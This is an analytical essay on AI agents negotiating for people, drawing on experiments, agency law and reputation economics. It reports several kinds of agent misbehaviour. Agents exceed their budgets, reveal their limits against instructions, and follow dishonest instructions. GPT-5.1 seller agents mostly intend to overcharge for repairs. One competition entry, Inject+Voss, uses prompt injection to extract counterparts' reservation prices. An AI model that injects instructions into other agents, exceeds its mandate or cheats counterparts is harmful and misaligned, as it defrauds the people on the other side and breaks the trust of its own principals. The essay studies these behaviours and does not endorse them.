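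In an earlier experiment without AI, groups of people had captured about 54 percent of the largest possible surplus. Access to the Delegate added roughly eight percentage points, while the Advisor added less than one and the Coach fewer than three. Only the Delegate's gain was statistically significant (p = 0.033), and it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons (p = 0.10), so the evidence that delegation helped is suggestive. But only 19 percent of players chose the Delegate when asked which they would use again, while 44 percent chose the Advisor.

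Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference in results to a "human filter". People who received good suggestions often changed or ignored them and went back to the cautious, even-looking swaps that groups without AI had favoured, such as one chip for one chip. These swaps can leave both sides worse off than a trade that looks less even. Suppose a green chip is worth 80 cents to Ana and 40 to Ben, while a red one is worth 30 cents to Ana and 50 to Ben. If she gives him one red chip for one green, she gains 50 cents and he gains 10. If she gives him seven red for five green, she gains $1.90 and he gains $1.50. Both gain more from the second trade, and their gains are proportionally closer.

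The filter does not fully explain the gap in joint surplus between Delegate and Advisor games. Players made about as many accepted offers with the Advisor's help as the Delegate did, and these created nearly as much joint surplus per trade (3.20 against 3.29). The gap came largely from the offers that people made on their own, which created 3.11 per trade in Delegate games and 2.68 in Advisor games. Zhu and colleagues think the Delegate's bolder trades improved the other offers in the same games, and they estimate that unassisted counterparts gained 21.6 percent more surplus as a result. Time pressure may also have contributed, because the model took more than ten seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left people less time to consider the advice.

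The habit of swapping one for one was mostly a waste in this game, where players appeared under names such as Bear and Bird and only chips counted towards their bonus. Between people who expect to trade for years, an even-looking swap may help to preserve the relationship, because each can see that the other isn't trying to take advantage. The experiment didn't reward that. A principal who delegates fully avoids needless caution but loses the chance to notice that an offer would offend someone she knows. Zhu and colleagues suggest giving users a short period in which to veto a delegate's move. The desk seller could then let most offers through but block the $58 offer to her oldest customer.

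### Whether people ask for different things when they delegate

A veto helps only if the principal still wants to treat the counterpart well. Delegation may change what people want, or at least what they are willing to ask for. Two lines of research offer conflicting evidence on whether it makes people more or less considerate of the counterpart.

In *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented by Autonomous Agents* (2018), Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch found that people who acted through an agent made fairer offers than people who dealt with each other directly. This held in both the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing, and the impunity game, in which a refusal costs only the person who refuses. The impunity game result is more informative because the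 proposer has nothing to fear from making a mean offer.

De Melo and his co-authors argue that programming an agent makes people think ahead, consider the other side's position and fall back on general rules such as fairness. In support, they found that people also became fairer with no agent involved when they had to decide in advance how they would respond to each possible situation. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), the same researchers found that people programmed self-driving cars to cooperate more than they did when driving themselves. They attributed this to selfish short-term rewards becoming less prominent.

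This kind of fairness could be strict, as people who acted through agents were also less likely to accept unfair offers or to reach a deal with an unfair counterpart in a negotiation. A buyer who thinks in general rules may pay the desk seller a good price, yet have his agent walk away the one time she asks for too much, whereas the businessmen Macaulay studied would have telephoned her.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) found that people were less honest when they delegated a task to a machine, and that their honesty depended on how they instructed it. Participants rolled a die and earned more for reporting a higher number, so they could make money by lying. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95 percent were honest. Among those who delegated the reporting, about 75 percent were honest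 if they had to write an explicit rule for what to report after each roll, about half if they chose the data the machine would learn from, and between 12 and 16 percent if they only set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit.

The dial let people profit from a lie without having to ask for one. Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" can hardly avoid noticing that he is asking for a lie, but turning a dial towards profit feels more like stating a preference. The participants in the fairness experiments were closer to the rule writers, because they had to say what the agent should do in particular situations, and each choice showed how much another person would get.

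The interface can't be the whole explanation, because even people who wrote explicit rules lied more than those who reported the rolls themselves. The task also matters. When two people split a sum of money, a stingy offer clearly hurts the other person, and most people know what a fair offer is. When someone misreports a die roll, only the researchers lose money, so participants may not have felt that they were hurting anyone.

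Bargaining for a desk has features of both. The buyer will see the seller again, but he may tell his agent only to "get me the best price". That instruction works much like the dial, because he doesn't have to decide whether the agent should invent a rival offer or exploit the seller's need for quick cash. NegotiateAI's menu of bargaining styles is vague in the same way. A better intake interview would describe a few situations and ask what the agent should do, such as "She says she needs the money this week. Should I lower my offer?" A buyer who has to answer that question is more likely to think about the seller.

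Köbis and his co-authors also tested instructions in ordinary language, and people did not consistently request more cheating from machines than from human agents. But the machines were much more likely than the human agents to follow fully dishonest instructions. An employee might refuse to lie to a supplier the firm has known for 20 years. An employer who has relied on such refusals to protect the relationship loses that protection when software takes over the job.

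### Whom the deal binds

When an agent departs from its principal's wishes, the counterpart will still usually expect the principal to honour the deal. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) applies the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's 1651 account of this problem to AI agents. Hobbes held that someone who makes an agreement on another person's authority binds that person as if they had made it themselves, but that nobody is bound by an agreement that goes beyond the authority they gave.

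Modern law protects the counterpart more than that. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's influential summary of US common law, a human agent can bind a principal through actual authority, which comes from what the principal told the agent, or apparent authority, which comes from what the principal led the counterpart to believe. Suppose the desk seller employs a shop assistant and privately tells him not to go below $50. If he sells the desk for $45 to a customer who reasonably assumes that he can set prices, the seller has to honour the sale, though she can seek the $5 from him. She generally doesn't have to honour it if the customer knew about the limit. She also becomes bound if she learns what happened and accepts the sale anyway, which lawyers call ratification.

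An AI negotiator does not fit these rules neatly, because a program is not a legal person. The *Restatement* classifies software as an instrument of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions unexpectedly. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which 49 US states have adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Together, the *Restatement* and the Act make it hard for a principal to escape a deal by saying that the software did not follow instructions.

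Suppose the buyer tells his agent to spend no more than $70, and it agrees to $75. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found agents overrunning budgets this way. If the seller's side had no sign of the limit, the buyer will probably owe $75. Unlike a shop assistant, the program has no money of its own to repay him with. He may have a claim against the company that supplied the program, depending on their contract, but software companies commonly limit their liability.

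Courts and tribunals have decided only a few relevant cases. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement travel. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, the tribunal did not decide when a chatbot's promise becomes a contract.

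A principal is more likely to escape a deal if the counterpart knew it was a mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled against a trading platform that had reversed automated cryptocurrency trades made at about 250 times the market rate. The programs followed fixed rules, so the majority asked what the programmer had known or believed, and found no knowledge of a mistake that would have cancelled the trades. This test is harder to apply to a language model, because its programmers cannot foresee each offer. The car dealer that withdrew its chatbot's buy-back offer would have a good argument if the price was so high that any customer must have seen the error. Its position would be weaker if the offer was merely generous and the customer had already accepted it.

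The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) is a template from the United Nations commission on trade law that countries can choose to enact. It attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system. Under an optional provision, the other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

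凤凰网 reported that Anthropic has explored having users supply a signed document that sets out an agent's task and the rules it must follow. This would help show what a principal had asked for. But it would restrict what the agent could agree with a counterpart only if the counterpart had seen it, and a principal would not want to show a document that revealed his reservation price. One solution is to show the counterpart a separate document that states only the agent's authority, for example that a person must approve any purchase over $500.

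None of these rules helps with the wish to be fair. If the seller's agent charges a regular customer $58 when she wanted him to pay $50, the contract is valid, because the price was within her limits and he agreed to it. If she finds out what her agent charged, she can still return the $8, much as Macaulay's sellers gave up money they could legally have collected.

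## Warmth, concessions and restraint within one negotiation

The desk seller can return the $8 because she knows the buyer and expects to see him again. Two agents that meet only once have no shared history or future deals to protect, so any consideration they show each other comes from their mandates or the models they run on.

### The MIT negotiation competition

In February 2025, Michelle Vaccaro, then a doctoral student at MIT, and colleagues including Jared Curhan invited people to write prompts for AI negotiators, then set the agents against each other. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on 180,098 negotiations and 278 entrants from more than 40 countries.

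Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model from 2024. The organisers began each agent's instructions by telling it to forget everything about negotiation and follow only the advice below, which was the entrant's prompt. This couldn't erase what the model had learned, but in pilot tests it made the agents follow their entrants' prompts more closely.

Entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp. In the preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over a used table. The final round had 197 agents and three exercises: the sale of a used chair, a rental contract between a landlord and a tenant, and an employment contract. The chair sale involved only price. The seller could get $40 from a furniture store, and the buyer could get a similar chair for $120, which left $80 of surplus to divide. The two contracts covered several issues, so agents could also create value. Each agent met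 every other agent twice in each exercise, once in each role.

The organisers scored agents on the value they claimed, the value they created with the other side, the number of messages they needed and the subjective value that counterpart agents reported on a questionnaire Curhan had helped develop for people. To check whether such ratings are meaningful, the researchers had a model read transcripts of human negotiators and predict how each person had rated the experience. Over 228 cases, the predictions correlated at 0.58 with the people's own ratings.

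GPT-4.5, a larger model, then scored every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and again for dominance. Warmth meant friendliness, empathy and understanding the other side's needs, while dominance meant firmness and pressing one's own interests. A prompt could score high on both. Therapist 2.0, which told its agent to build rapport and then use everything it learned to get a better price, scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. One of the researchers scored a fifth of the prompts by hand, and those scores largely matched the model's. The scores measure what entrants asked for, which may differ from how their agents behaved.

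### More deals on slightly worse terms

Warm agents closed more deals in every exercise. That mattered because about a third of the negotiations in the final round failed. A failed chair sale earned nothing, and a failed contract earned 500 points out of a possible 3,500.

In the rental contract exercise, Vaccaro and colleagues estimated that warmer agents would earn more per negotiation but less per deal. With dominance held equal, an agent with a warmth score of 80 would earn about 271 more points per negotiation than one with a score of 20, counting failures (the average was about 1,900). In negotiations that ended in a deal, the warmer agent would earn about 107 fewer points. Warm agents also got worse terms per deal in the table and employment exercises, but in the chair sale the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

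In completed chair sales, 60 more points of dominance were associated with about $4.80 more for the agent's side. The gain was smaller in the employment contract, and the table and rental exercises showed no clear gain per deal. Vaccaro and her colleagues describe dominant agents as prone to impasse, and those agents did have longer conversations, which failed more often. But in the final round an agent's dominance score had no clear effect on whether it closed a deal, so the evidence that dominance prevents agreement is weaker than the evidence that warmth helps agents reach it.

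A higher deal rate can outweigh a smaller share of the surplus. Suppose the desk seller has ten desks and ten buyers, with $30 of surplus in each possible sale. A warm agent sells eight desks and gets $12 of the surplus each time, or $96 in total. A tough agent gets $16 each time but sells only five, or $80 in total. The tough agent would have to sell more than six desks to come out ahead.

This calculation assumes that the seller cannot replace a lost sale. If she has one desk and a line of similar buyers, the tough agent can fail with the first and probably still get its $16 from another before long. The competition gave each pair of agents one attempt in each role. In real marketplaces, a failed negotiation may matter less because an agent can negotiate with many counterparts at once, as agents on NegotiateAI do.

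Aggressive bargaining succeeded in at least one other experiment. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), from Google DeepMind, compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical programs in games with more than two players. The statistical programs gained the most, even though other players often rejected their aggressive proposals. The people and the language models had similar total gains, though the language models traded more cautiously.

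Warmth may also be less useful with newer models. In *AgenticPay* (Liu, Gu and Song, 2026), agents haggled over items ranging from used phones to whole businesses in 111 simulated tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 reached a deal every time, on average within five rounds. A warm prompt can't raise a deal rate of 100 percent, so it might only make the terms worse. However, those agents were not prompted to be ruthless, and a few such prompts might cause negotiations to fail again.

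Curhan told Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, since that side may stay no matter how badly the other treats it.

Warmth was not randomly assigned to the agents, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better prompts in other ways. One prompt that scored zero on both traits read, in full, "Be the worst negotiator possible". The two scores together explained one percent or less of the variation in what agents earned in the final round, so many warm agents did badly.

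The overall winner, NegoMate, owed much of its success to preparation. Its prompt made the model work out its goals, its walk-away point and a plan for concessions before it bargained, and hide all of this from the counterpart. NegoMate earned the most points in the contract exercises and had the second-highest subjective value.

The 157 entrants who can be tracked between rounds wrote colder and more dominant prompts, on average, after seeing their preliminary results. If principals in real markets react to disappointing deals in the same way, they may give their agents harsher instructions even where this loses them money.

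### The entry that tricked its counterparts

One entry, Inject+Voss, used prompt injection to get counterparts to reveal their private limits, sending them a message that looked like a technical instruction. In one chair sale, the buyer's agent disclosed that it would pay up to $120, and the seller's agent sold at exactly that price. The buyer could have bought a similar chair from the store for the same price, so the seller got the entire $80 of surplus.

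The entry ranked second among all agents in value claimed but in the bottom 12 percent for subjective value, which kept it from winning. Vaccaro and colleagues compare this result with research finding that exploitative tactics damage relationships between people.

That comparison may rely too heavily on the ratings. In completed chair sales, counterparts gave ratings of about 5.7 on a seven-point scale almost regardless of the other agent's warmth, and sixty extra points of warmth changed the rating by only about a hundredth of a point. Ratings fell mainly when the talks failed. Inject+Voss also had instructions to answer every offer with the same objection when its trick did not work, so its poor ratings may reflect stalled talks. An agent that had revealed its principal's limit may not have detected a problem. A human trader who found out about the trick would stop buying and perhaps warn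 others.

### Who gives way

In the Sefrou bazaar, the two sides took turns making concessions, and each could interpret the other's. If agents do the same, they should concede at a similar pace and settle near the middle. A few experiments have tested this prediction.

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used a house sale that people had negotiated in an earlier study for *LLM Rationalis?*. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People settled at a median of $230,000, which splits the surplus equally. The researchers had four small OpenAI models play both sides, 100 times each.

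| Negotiators | Median price | Seller's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% |

With GPT-4.1-mini, the buyer's offers centred on $225,000 and the seller's on $228,000, so the seller made nearly all the concessions. Some sellers also revealed their minimum price early, against instructions, which helps explain the result.

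Shah and colleagues described the timing of concessions by fitting an S-shaped curve to each side's offers, y = d + b tanh(ax − c), where x is the round and y the offer. Offers move more suddenly when |a| is larger. Most of the movement happens within about 1.32/|a| rounds, so they defined a rigidity index for a negotiation of T rounds as 1 − 1.32/(|a|T). The index is 0.67 if most of the movement takes two rounds out of six, and 0 if it takes all six.

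Human buyers scored 0.64 and human sellers 0.72, which means both held firm for a while and then moved quickly. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.01 as a buyer and 0.58 as a seller. The index does not measure whether a concession answered the one before it. But two sides that matched each other's moves would probably have similar curves, and here only the human buyers and sellers did.

Circumstances also had little effect on the small models. When one side or the other had a better outside option and more time, GPT-4o-mini still settled at $225,000 in all six versions that included details of the house.

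Agents can also concede without asking for anything back. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about what their counterparts wanted in a negotiation over several issues. The agents described those wishes accurately but often failed to use them. In the strawberry deal, a grower who did the same would realise that the grocer wants Tuesday delivery and offer it without asking for the extra $100.

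The researchers then required agents to state what they wanted in return for each concession before making an offer. Individual turns looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient. A human negotiator who proposes a trade has usually worked out that it is worth making, but these agents could propose one without doing so.

The opening offer seems to matter more. Cosentino and colleagues found that agreements followed it more closely than they followed what the two sides actually valued. In the simulated camera sales of *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), the average price was lower when the buyer opened. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared 1,080 supply-chain negotiations that the buyer opened with 1,080 that the seller opened. The final quantity and payment followed the opening offer much more closely when the buyer made it. Going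 first is not always necessary, though. NegoMate was prompted never to name a price first.

In the camera sales, smaller models acting as buyers sometimes took back a concession by offering one price and then a lower one, which the rules of bargaining in Sefrou forbade. The paper on the camera experiment interprets this as instability, since a buyer who does this gives confusing signals about what he would pay.

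### What agents do when they know the other side's limit

During shortages, the market women whom Mintz studied in Haiti asked regular customers for lower prices than they could have charged. An experimenter can test whether agents show similar restraint by telling them exactly how far the other side could go. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues did this with ten models in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), usually pairing each model with a copy of itself. The agents had instructions to maximise their own gains, so any restraint had to come from the model.

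In one game, two agents traded goods that they valued differently. Each agent knew only its own values in the first condition, also knew which good the other preferred in the second, and knew the other's exact values in the third. Two Claude Sonnet 5 agents played the same market under all three conditions. They swapped one X for one Y in the first, capturing 50 percent of the largest possible gain; two X for two Y in the second, capturing 100 percent; and one X for two Y in the third, capturing 75 percent.

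The third deal was worse than the second, as an example with invented values shows. Suppose each X is worth $1 to agent A and $3 to agent B, and each Y is worth $3 to A and $1 to B. If A gives two Xs for two Ys, each agent gains $4. If A gives only one X for two Ys, A gains $5 and B gains $1. B may accept because it is still better off than without a trade, but their combined gain falls from $8 to $6.

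The researchers called a counteroffer extractive if it raised the proposer's gain while lowering both the other agent's gain and the total. In markets that gave the second agent more room for this, GPT-6 Sol made 0.63 such counteroffers per negotiation when it knew only the other agent's preferences and 1.50 when it knew the exact values. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1 percent of the maximum and the first agent's fell by 22.5 percent, so about half of what the first agent lost went to neither side.

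The researchers also ran a haggling game over a single good and an auction in which three buyers and three sellers each named one price without discussion. The table compares results when agents had limited information with results when they had exact values. In the limited condition, agents in the swaps and auctions knew the order of the other agents' values, while agents in the haggling game knew only whether a profitable price existed.

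| Game and model | Limited information | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
| **Swaps (% of largest possible gain)** | | |
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2 | 88.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 | 85.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9 | 79.0 |
| **Auction (% of largest possible gain)** | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |
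| **Haggling, six messages (score from 0 to 1)** | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |

In the swaps, exact values hurt models that were already doing well, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, and helped some that had been missing good trades. GPT-6 Luna also became greedier, but the better trades it found outweighed the damage. When the researchers increased the number of goods from two to ten, exact values helped nine of the ten models, because good swaps were much harder to find.

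The auction losses occurred because buyers and sellers who knew each other's exact values tended to hold out for better prices. Suppose the desk buyer knows that the seller would take $40, and she knows that he would pay $70. He bids $45, she asks for $65, and no sale takes place, though any price from $40 to $70 would have suited both. With exact values, sellers on all ten models asked for more above their costs, and buyers on nine of the ten offered less. The auction's rules gave them no chance to correct the mistake. All six tested pairings of different models also did worse with exact values.

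Models such as GPT-6 Sol probably seemed moderate under limited information in large part because they did not know how much they could get. The experiment does not test agents whose principals have asked them to be fair, and such a request might restrain them.

In the haggling game, a seller and a buyer took turns sending messages, and whoever sent the last one could only accept or refuse. The fairness score is 4s(1 − s), where s is the seller's share of the surplus, so an equal split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores 0.36. A failed negotiation scores 0.

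When negotiations were limited to two messages, one side made a single offer and the other accepted or rejected it. When GPT-5.1 agents knew both sides' price limits, sellers got 97.3 percent of the surplus in completed deals if they made the offer and 0.4 percent if they received it. People usually refuse offers that low, even at a cost to themselves.

With six messages, most models shared more evenly. In completed deals with exact values, Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from 0.24 to 0.92 and GPT-6 Sol's from 0.06 to 0.83. The agents became fairer only when the other side could make a counteroffer. Grok 4.7 hardly changed even then. Its sellers got 98.7 percent of the surplus when they opened and 17.4 percent when the buyer did.

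GPT-5.1 agents that had been making concessions sometimes demanded a larger share once their counterpart could no longer make a counteroffer. With exact values, 17 of the model's 30 six-message negotiations reached the fifth message, the last chance to make an offer. In 13 of those 17, the agent making that offer demanded a larger share than it had before. Under limited information, this happened in two negotiations.

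A marketplace could use exact values without revealing them to the bargainers. Erdogan and colleagues gave the values to a mediator instructed to maximise the total gain, while leaving both agents free to refuse its proposals. The results were close to the best possible.

### A norm or a style

A relational norm depends on who the counterpart is or how it has behaved, while a style is how an agent writes to everyone. Language models learned to write from human text, in which polite people often compromise, and developers further train them to be agreeable. One agent's courteous message may simply make a courteous, accommodating reply more likely. Shah and colleagues suggest something like this for o4-mini, which opened by building rapport even where firmness might have worked better.

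One way to tell the two apart is to test whether an agent stays warm when told that its counterpart is a machine. The people who entered the MIT competition knew that their agents would face machines, but the researchers did not compare agents that had been told this with agents that had not. The researchers could run the chair sale twice, labelling the counterpart as a person in one version and a program in the other. With GPT-4o-mini, a thousand such negotiations cost less than a dollar. Project Swap's cooperative agents gave things up in a market made up entirely of agents, but that market, unlike most, had a friendly purpose.

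In completed rental deals, an agent lost about 1.75 points for each extra point of its own warmth and gained about 1.68 for each extra point of its counterpart's, so nearly everything that warm agents gave up went to the other side. Counterparts reciprocated warmth in their language but not in their concessions, which left the warm agents with worse terms. Agents expressed a little more gratitude when they faced a warmer counterpart and a little less when they faced a more dominant one.

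It is less clear whether agents stop being warm when someone abuses their warmth. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that other agents routinely walked away from an entry called The Art of the Deal, whose prompt told it to lie, threaten and insult. In one chair sale, this agent called a buyer's offer laughable and refused to go below $140. The buyer thanked it for its honesty and left to buy one from the store for $120. An agent that ignored insults would also have left, because the price was too high. A proper test would vary the insults and hold the price fixed.

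Some agents object to a bad offer even when it is worded kindly. In one swap, GPT-5.1 called its counteroffer "more balanced" although it raised its own share of the gains from 26.7 to 93.3 percent. The other agent objected, and they reached a more even deal. Other agents accept bad offers made in a friendly way. Therapist 2.0 sold its chair, with a small cushion included, for $126 to a buyer that could have paid $120 at the store, and the buyer thanked it for the bonus.

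Most of this looks more like a style than a norm. The warmest prompts asked for kindness whatever the other side did. An entry called Mr. Nice Guy, for example, told its agent to be nice "regardless of the circumstances". A friendly tone can still benefit a seller who uses an agent for one-time sales, since it seems to keep counterparts talking. But she should tell the agent to ask for something in return whenever it makes a concession, because the other agent may offer only thanks.

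## Repeat custom when agents do the buying and selling

When two principals trade every week instead of once, each risks losing future business by cheating. That risk can keep their agents honest even if neither mandate includes an instruction to be honest. A short calculation shows how much future business is needed.

### When honesty pays

Suppose the strawberry grower delivers to the same grocer every week and gains $10 (g) each time. If the grocer dropped her, she could sell the same berries to strangers and gain $4, her outside option (o). She could also cheat one week by hiding old berries under the fresh ones, which would gain her an extra $20 (d). The grocer has a chance p of catching her, and if he does, he never buys from her again.

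She also has to weigh money now against money later. Let δ be what a dollar from next week's delivery is worth to her today, allowing for the chance that the delivery never happens. If she is 90 percent sure it will happen and doesn't mind waiting a week, δ is 0.9. A dollar from the delivery after that is worth δ², or 81 cents, and so on. Getting a dollar from every future delivery is therefore worth δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ), or $9 in this case.

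The grocer's custom brings her $6 more per delivery than strangers would (g − o). If he catches her, she loses that difference on every future delivery, so honesty pays if

d ≤ pδ(g − o)/(1 − δ).

Rearranging gives d/(d + p(g − o)) as the lowest δ that keeps her honest. If the grocer always catches cheating, this is 20/26, or 0.77. The table shows how it changes when she can sell to strangers for more, or when the grocer catches only half of all cheating. The last column gives the average number of further deliveries she must expect, if δ reflects only the chance that trade continues.

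| Situation | o | p | Lowest δ | Further deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $4 | 1 | 0.77 | 3.3 |
| Better outside option | $8 | 1 | 0.91 | 10 |
| Cheating harder to catch | $4 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 6.7 |

The condition assumes that nobody knows which delivery will be the last. If both sides knew, the supplier would have no reason to be honest on that one. The grocer would expect this, so being honest the week before wouldn't keep his trust, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier delivery, back to the first. The garment contractors who kept up their quality after learning that the work would end show that people don't always reason this way. The condition also assumes that the grocer stops buying from her if he catches her cheating.

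### What delegation does to the calculation

Faster search raises the value of the outside option. An agent can write to every grocer in the region in a few minutes, and if that lifts the grower's gain from strangers to $8, she needs to expect three times as many deliveries before honesty is the better choice. The grocer's agent can replace her just as easily, so he also has less reason to treat her well. But the incentive to be honest depends on the gap between g and o. If better search also finds her a grocer who suits her exactly, g rises too, and she has more to lose.

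Agents may not make search as easy as expected. Shahidi and colleagues point out that the internet mostly failed to remove price differences between sellers, contrary to many economists' expectations, partly because sellers found ways to make their offers hard to compare. They suggest that agents may run into similar obstacles.

Good records work in the other direction. The grocer's agent can log every delivery, match it against customers' complaints and notice a pattern that a busy shopkeeper would miss. This raises p. Speed helps as well, because a grower who can get away with four bad deliveries before anyone notices gains much more than $20. If grocers share their records, a cheat also loses her outside option, because strangers will no longer buy from her. With o at zero and certain detection, the lowest δ falls to 0.67. In the Sefrou bazaar, by contrast, a cheat kept most of his other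 customers. (Quick detection also helps cartels, whose members need to know when one of them has cut its price.)

Records have to be accurate as well as complete. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the grocer catches all cheating, so that cheating would cost the grower $54 in future gains. Suppose also that his agent mistakenly drops an honest supplier with probability q after each delivery. The cost of cheating becomes (p − q)δ(g − o)/(1 − δ + δq). If q is 15 percent, the cost is about $19.50, slightly less than the $20 she would make by cheating. She will probably lose the grocer before long whatever she does, so she may as well cheat. The garment manufacturer who got back 480 garments instead of 500 had good reason not to accuse anyone.

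A record of past deals affects the next deal only if the software supplies it to the model. If the grocer's agent finds in June that the grower sent old berries but has no note of it in July, the effect on the grower is the same as if no one had checked.

How far back an agent looks is a design choice too. In *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, Pant and Yu (2026) model an agent that responds to its partner's average cooperation over the last few periods. If it looks back five weeks, one bad delivery lowers the average by a fifth and stops counting after the fifth week. The agent's response also depends on how much it trusts the partner. An agent with very little trust hardly responds to good behaviour, even when returning it would benefit the agent, so a supplier who has lost that trust may find it hard to win back.

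Past conduct also needs to stay attached to whoever was responsible for it. On an online market, a seller with a bad record may be able to open a new account. Xie shows that the penalty for cheating can then be no larger than the cost of starting again. Suppose the grower would lose $54 by cheating, but could open a new account for $15 and get the same prices at once. Cheating would then cost her only $15, less than the $20 she makes from it.

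Shahidi and colleagues discuss ways to prevent this. A marketplace can require people to log in, but someone it bans may sign up again. A stricter method is to make people prove that they are unique humans, as the World Foundation does by scanning their irises. A reputation could then follow a person across accounts. But some people have legitimate reasons to hide who they are. Disney bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously because owners would have raised their prices if they had known who was buying.

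A market could also give every new account worse terms until the account has built up a record. This makes it expensive to start again with a new account, but honest newcomers get the worse terms too, much like the New York contractors who had no introduction.

Model updates raise a different problem, because an agent's behaviour can change while its account stays the same. The grocer may have two years of good experience with the grower's agent, but if her software provider installs a new model overnight, that experience becomes a weaker guide to what the agent will do tomorrow. A customer has the same difficulty when a trusted salesperson retires, but usually hears about it. An update can also affect many sellers' agents at once, so spreading orders across several of them would not protect a buyer.

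### What agents do with a counterpart's record

The calculation assumes that an agent will act on what it knows about bad behaviour. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), agents often had this knowledge but failed to use it.

Five agents, representing a company, a city transport department and three other groups, negotiated 20 projects in a row. Each project had five issues with four options each. The agents took turns proposing a complete package, which passed if four of the five supported it, including the proposer. One agent had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. The others could have passed a deal without it, since every project had packages that suited all four.

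The agents could carry only a trust score for each counterpart from one negotiation to the next, not transcripts. The score ranged from 0 to 1 and started at 0.5. In one version the model chose its own criteria for the score, and in another it followed a rubric. A third version used an older method, the beta reputation system, in which the model counts good and bad acts and a formula turns the counts into a score. In simple form, the score is (good + 1)/(good + bad + 2), so three good acts and one bad act give 4/6, or 0.67. Older acts gradually count for less.

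By the fifth project, in the main version of the experiment, agents using any of the three methods scored the saboteur below every honest party in at least 82.5 percent of their assessments. But agents that saw only the scores did not reach significantly more deals than agents without scores. The scores helped when the researchers also told the agents how to use them in proposals and votes. In groups with one hard bargainer, which held out for more than its minimum, Grok 4.1 Fast reached a deal 45.5 percent of the time without scores and 68.5 percent with scores and guidance.

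Neither the guidance alone nor better scores explain that gain. Agents with the guidance made deals only 49 percent of the time when every score stayed at 0.5. Agents without it made deals 35.5 percent of the time using the beta scores they had formed. When Sarker and colleagues gave those same scores to agents with the guidance, the rate rose to 66 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the more accurate scores of the two models but gained less from them, at most 16 percentage points.

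Many negotiations failed by one vote. A hard bargainer would reject an acceptable package to hold out for something better, and the saboteur would reject it too. Most of these hard bargainers had already given the saboteur their lowest score. They could have worked out that it would vote no, making their own vote decisive, but they almost never did.

This experiment is only indirect evidence about cheating, because a saboteur who wants no deal differs from a grower who wants to sell bad berries. It also involved a vote, while the grocer can simply leave a bad supplier and buy elsewhere. Trust could do little to help some other models, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a reasoning version of GPT-5.4 Mini reached deals more than 94 percent of the time without any scores.

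In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) tested cheating directly in a market resembling car repair, where the seller knows what the customer needs and the customer has trouble checking. Four sellers and four buyers, all GPT-5.1 agents, traded for 16 rounds. In each round, a buyer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and solving it was worth $10. A cheap repair cost the seller $2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost $6 and fixed both. Buyers could also stay out of the market and receive $1.60.

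In some markets, the sellers kept the same names throughout, so a buyer could avoid one who had cheated. In others, the names changed every round. When sellers were instructed to maximise their own earnings, buyers did much worse with fixed names, although they should do better if reputation works. The four buyers together made $55 over the 16 rounds with fixed names and $160 with changing names. They would have made $102 by not trading. When sellers had no stated objective, buyers did better with fixed names, making $184 compared with $103.

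In both cases most sellers intended to do the cheap repair and charge for the expensive one. Sellers without a stated objective cheated slightly less when buyers could identify them. Buyers focused mainly on price and kept returning to sellers once prices were low enough, even when they lost money. Erlei and Meub conclude that repeat dealings did little to limit fraud because the buyers did not punish it.

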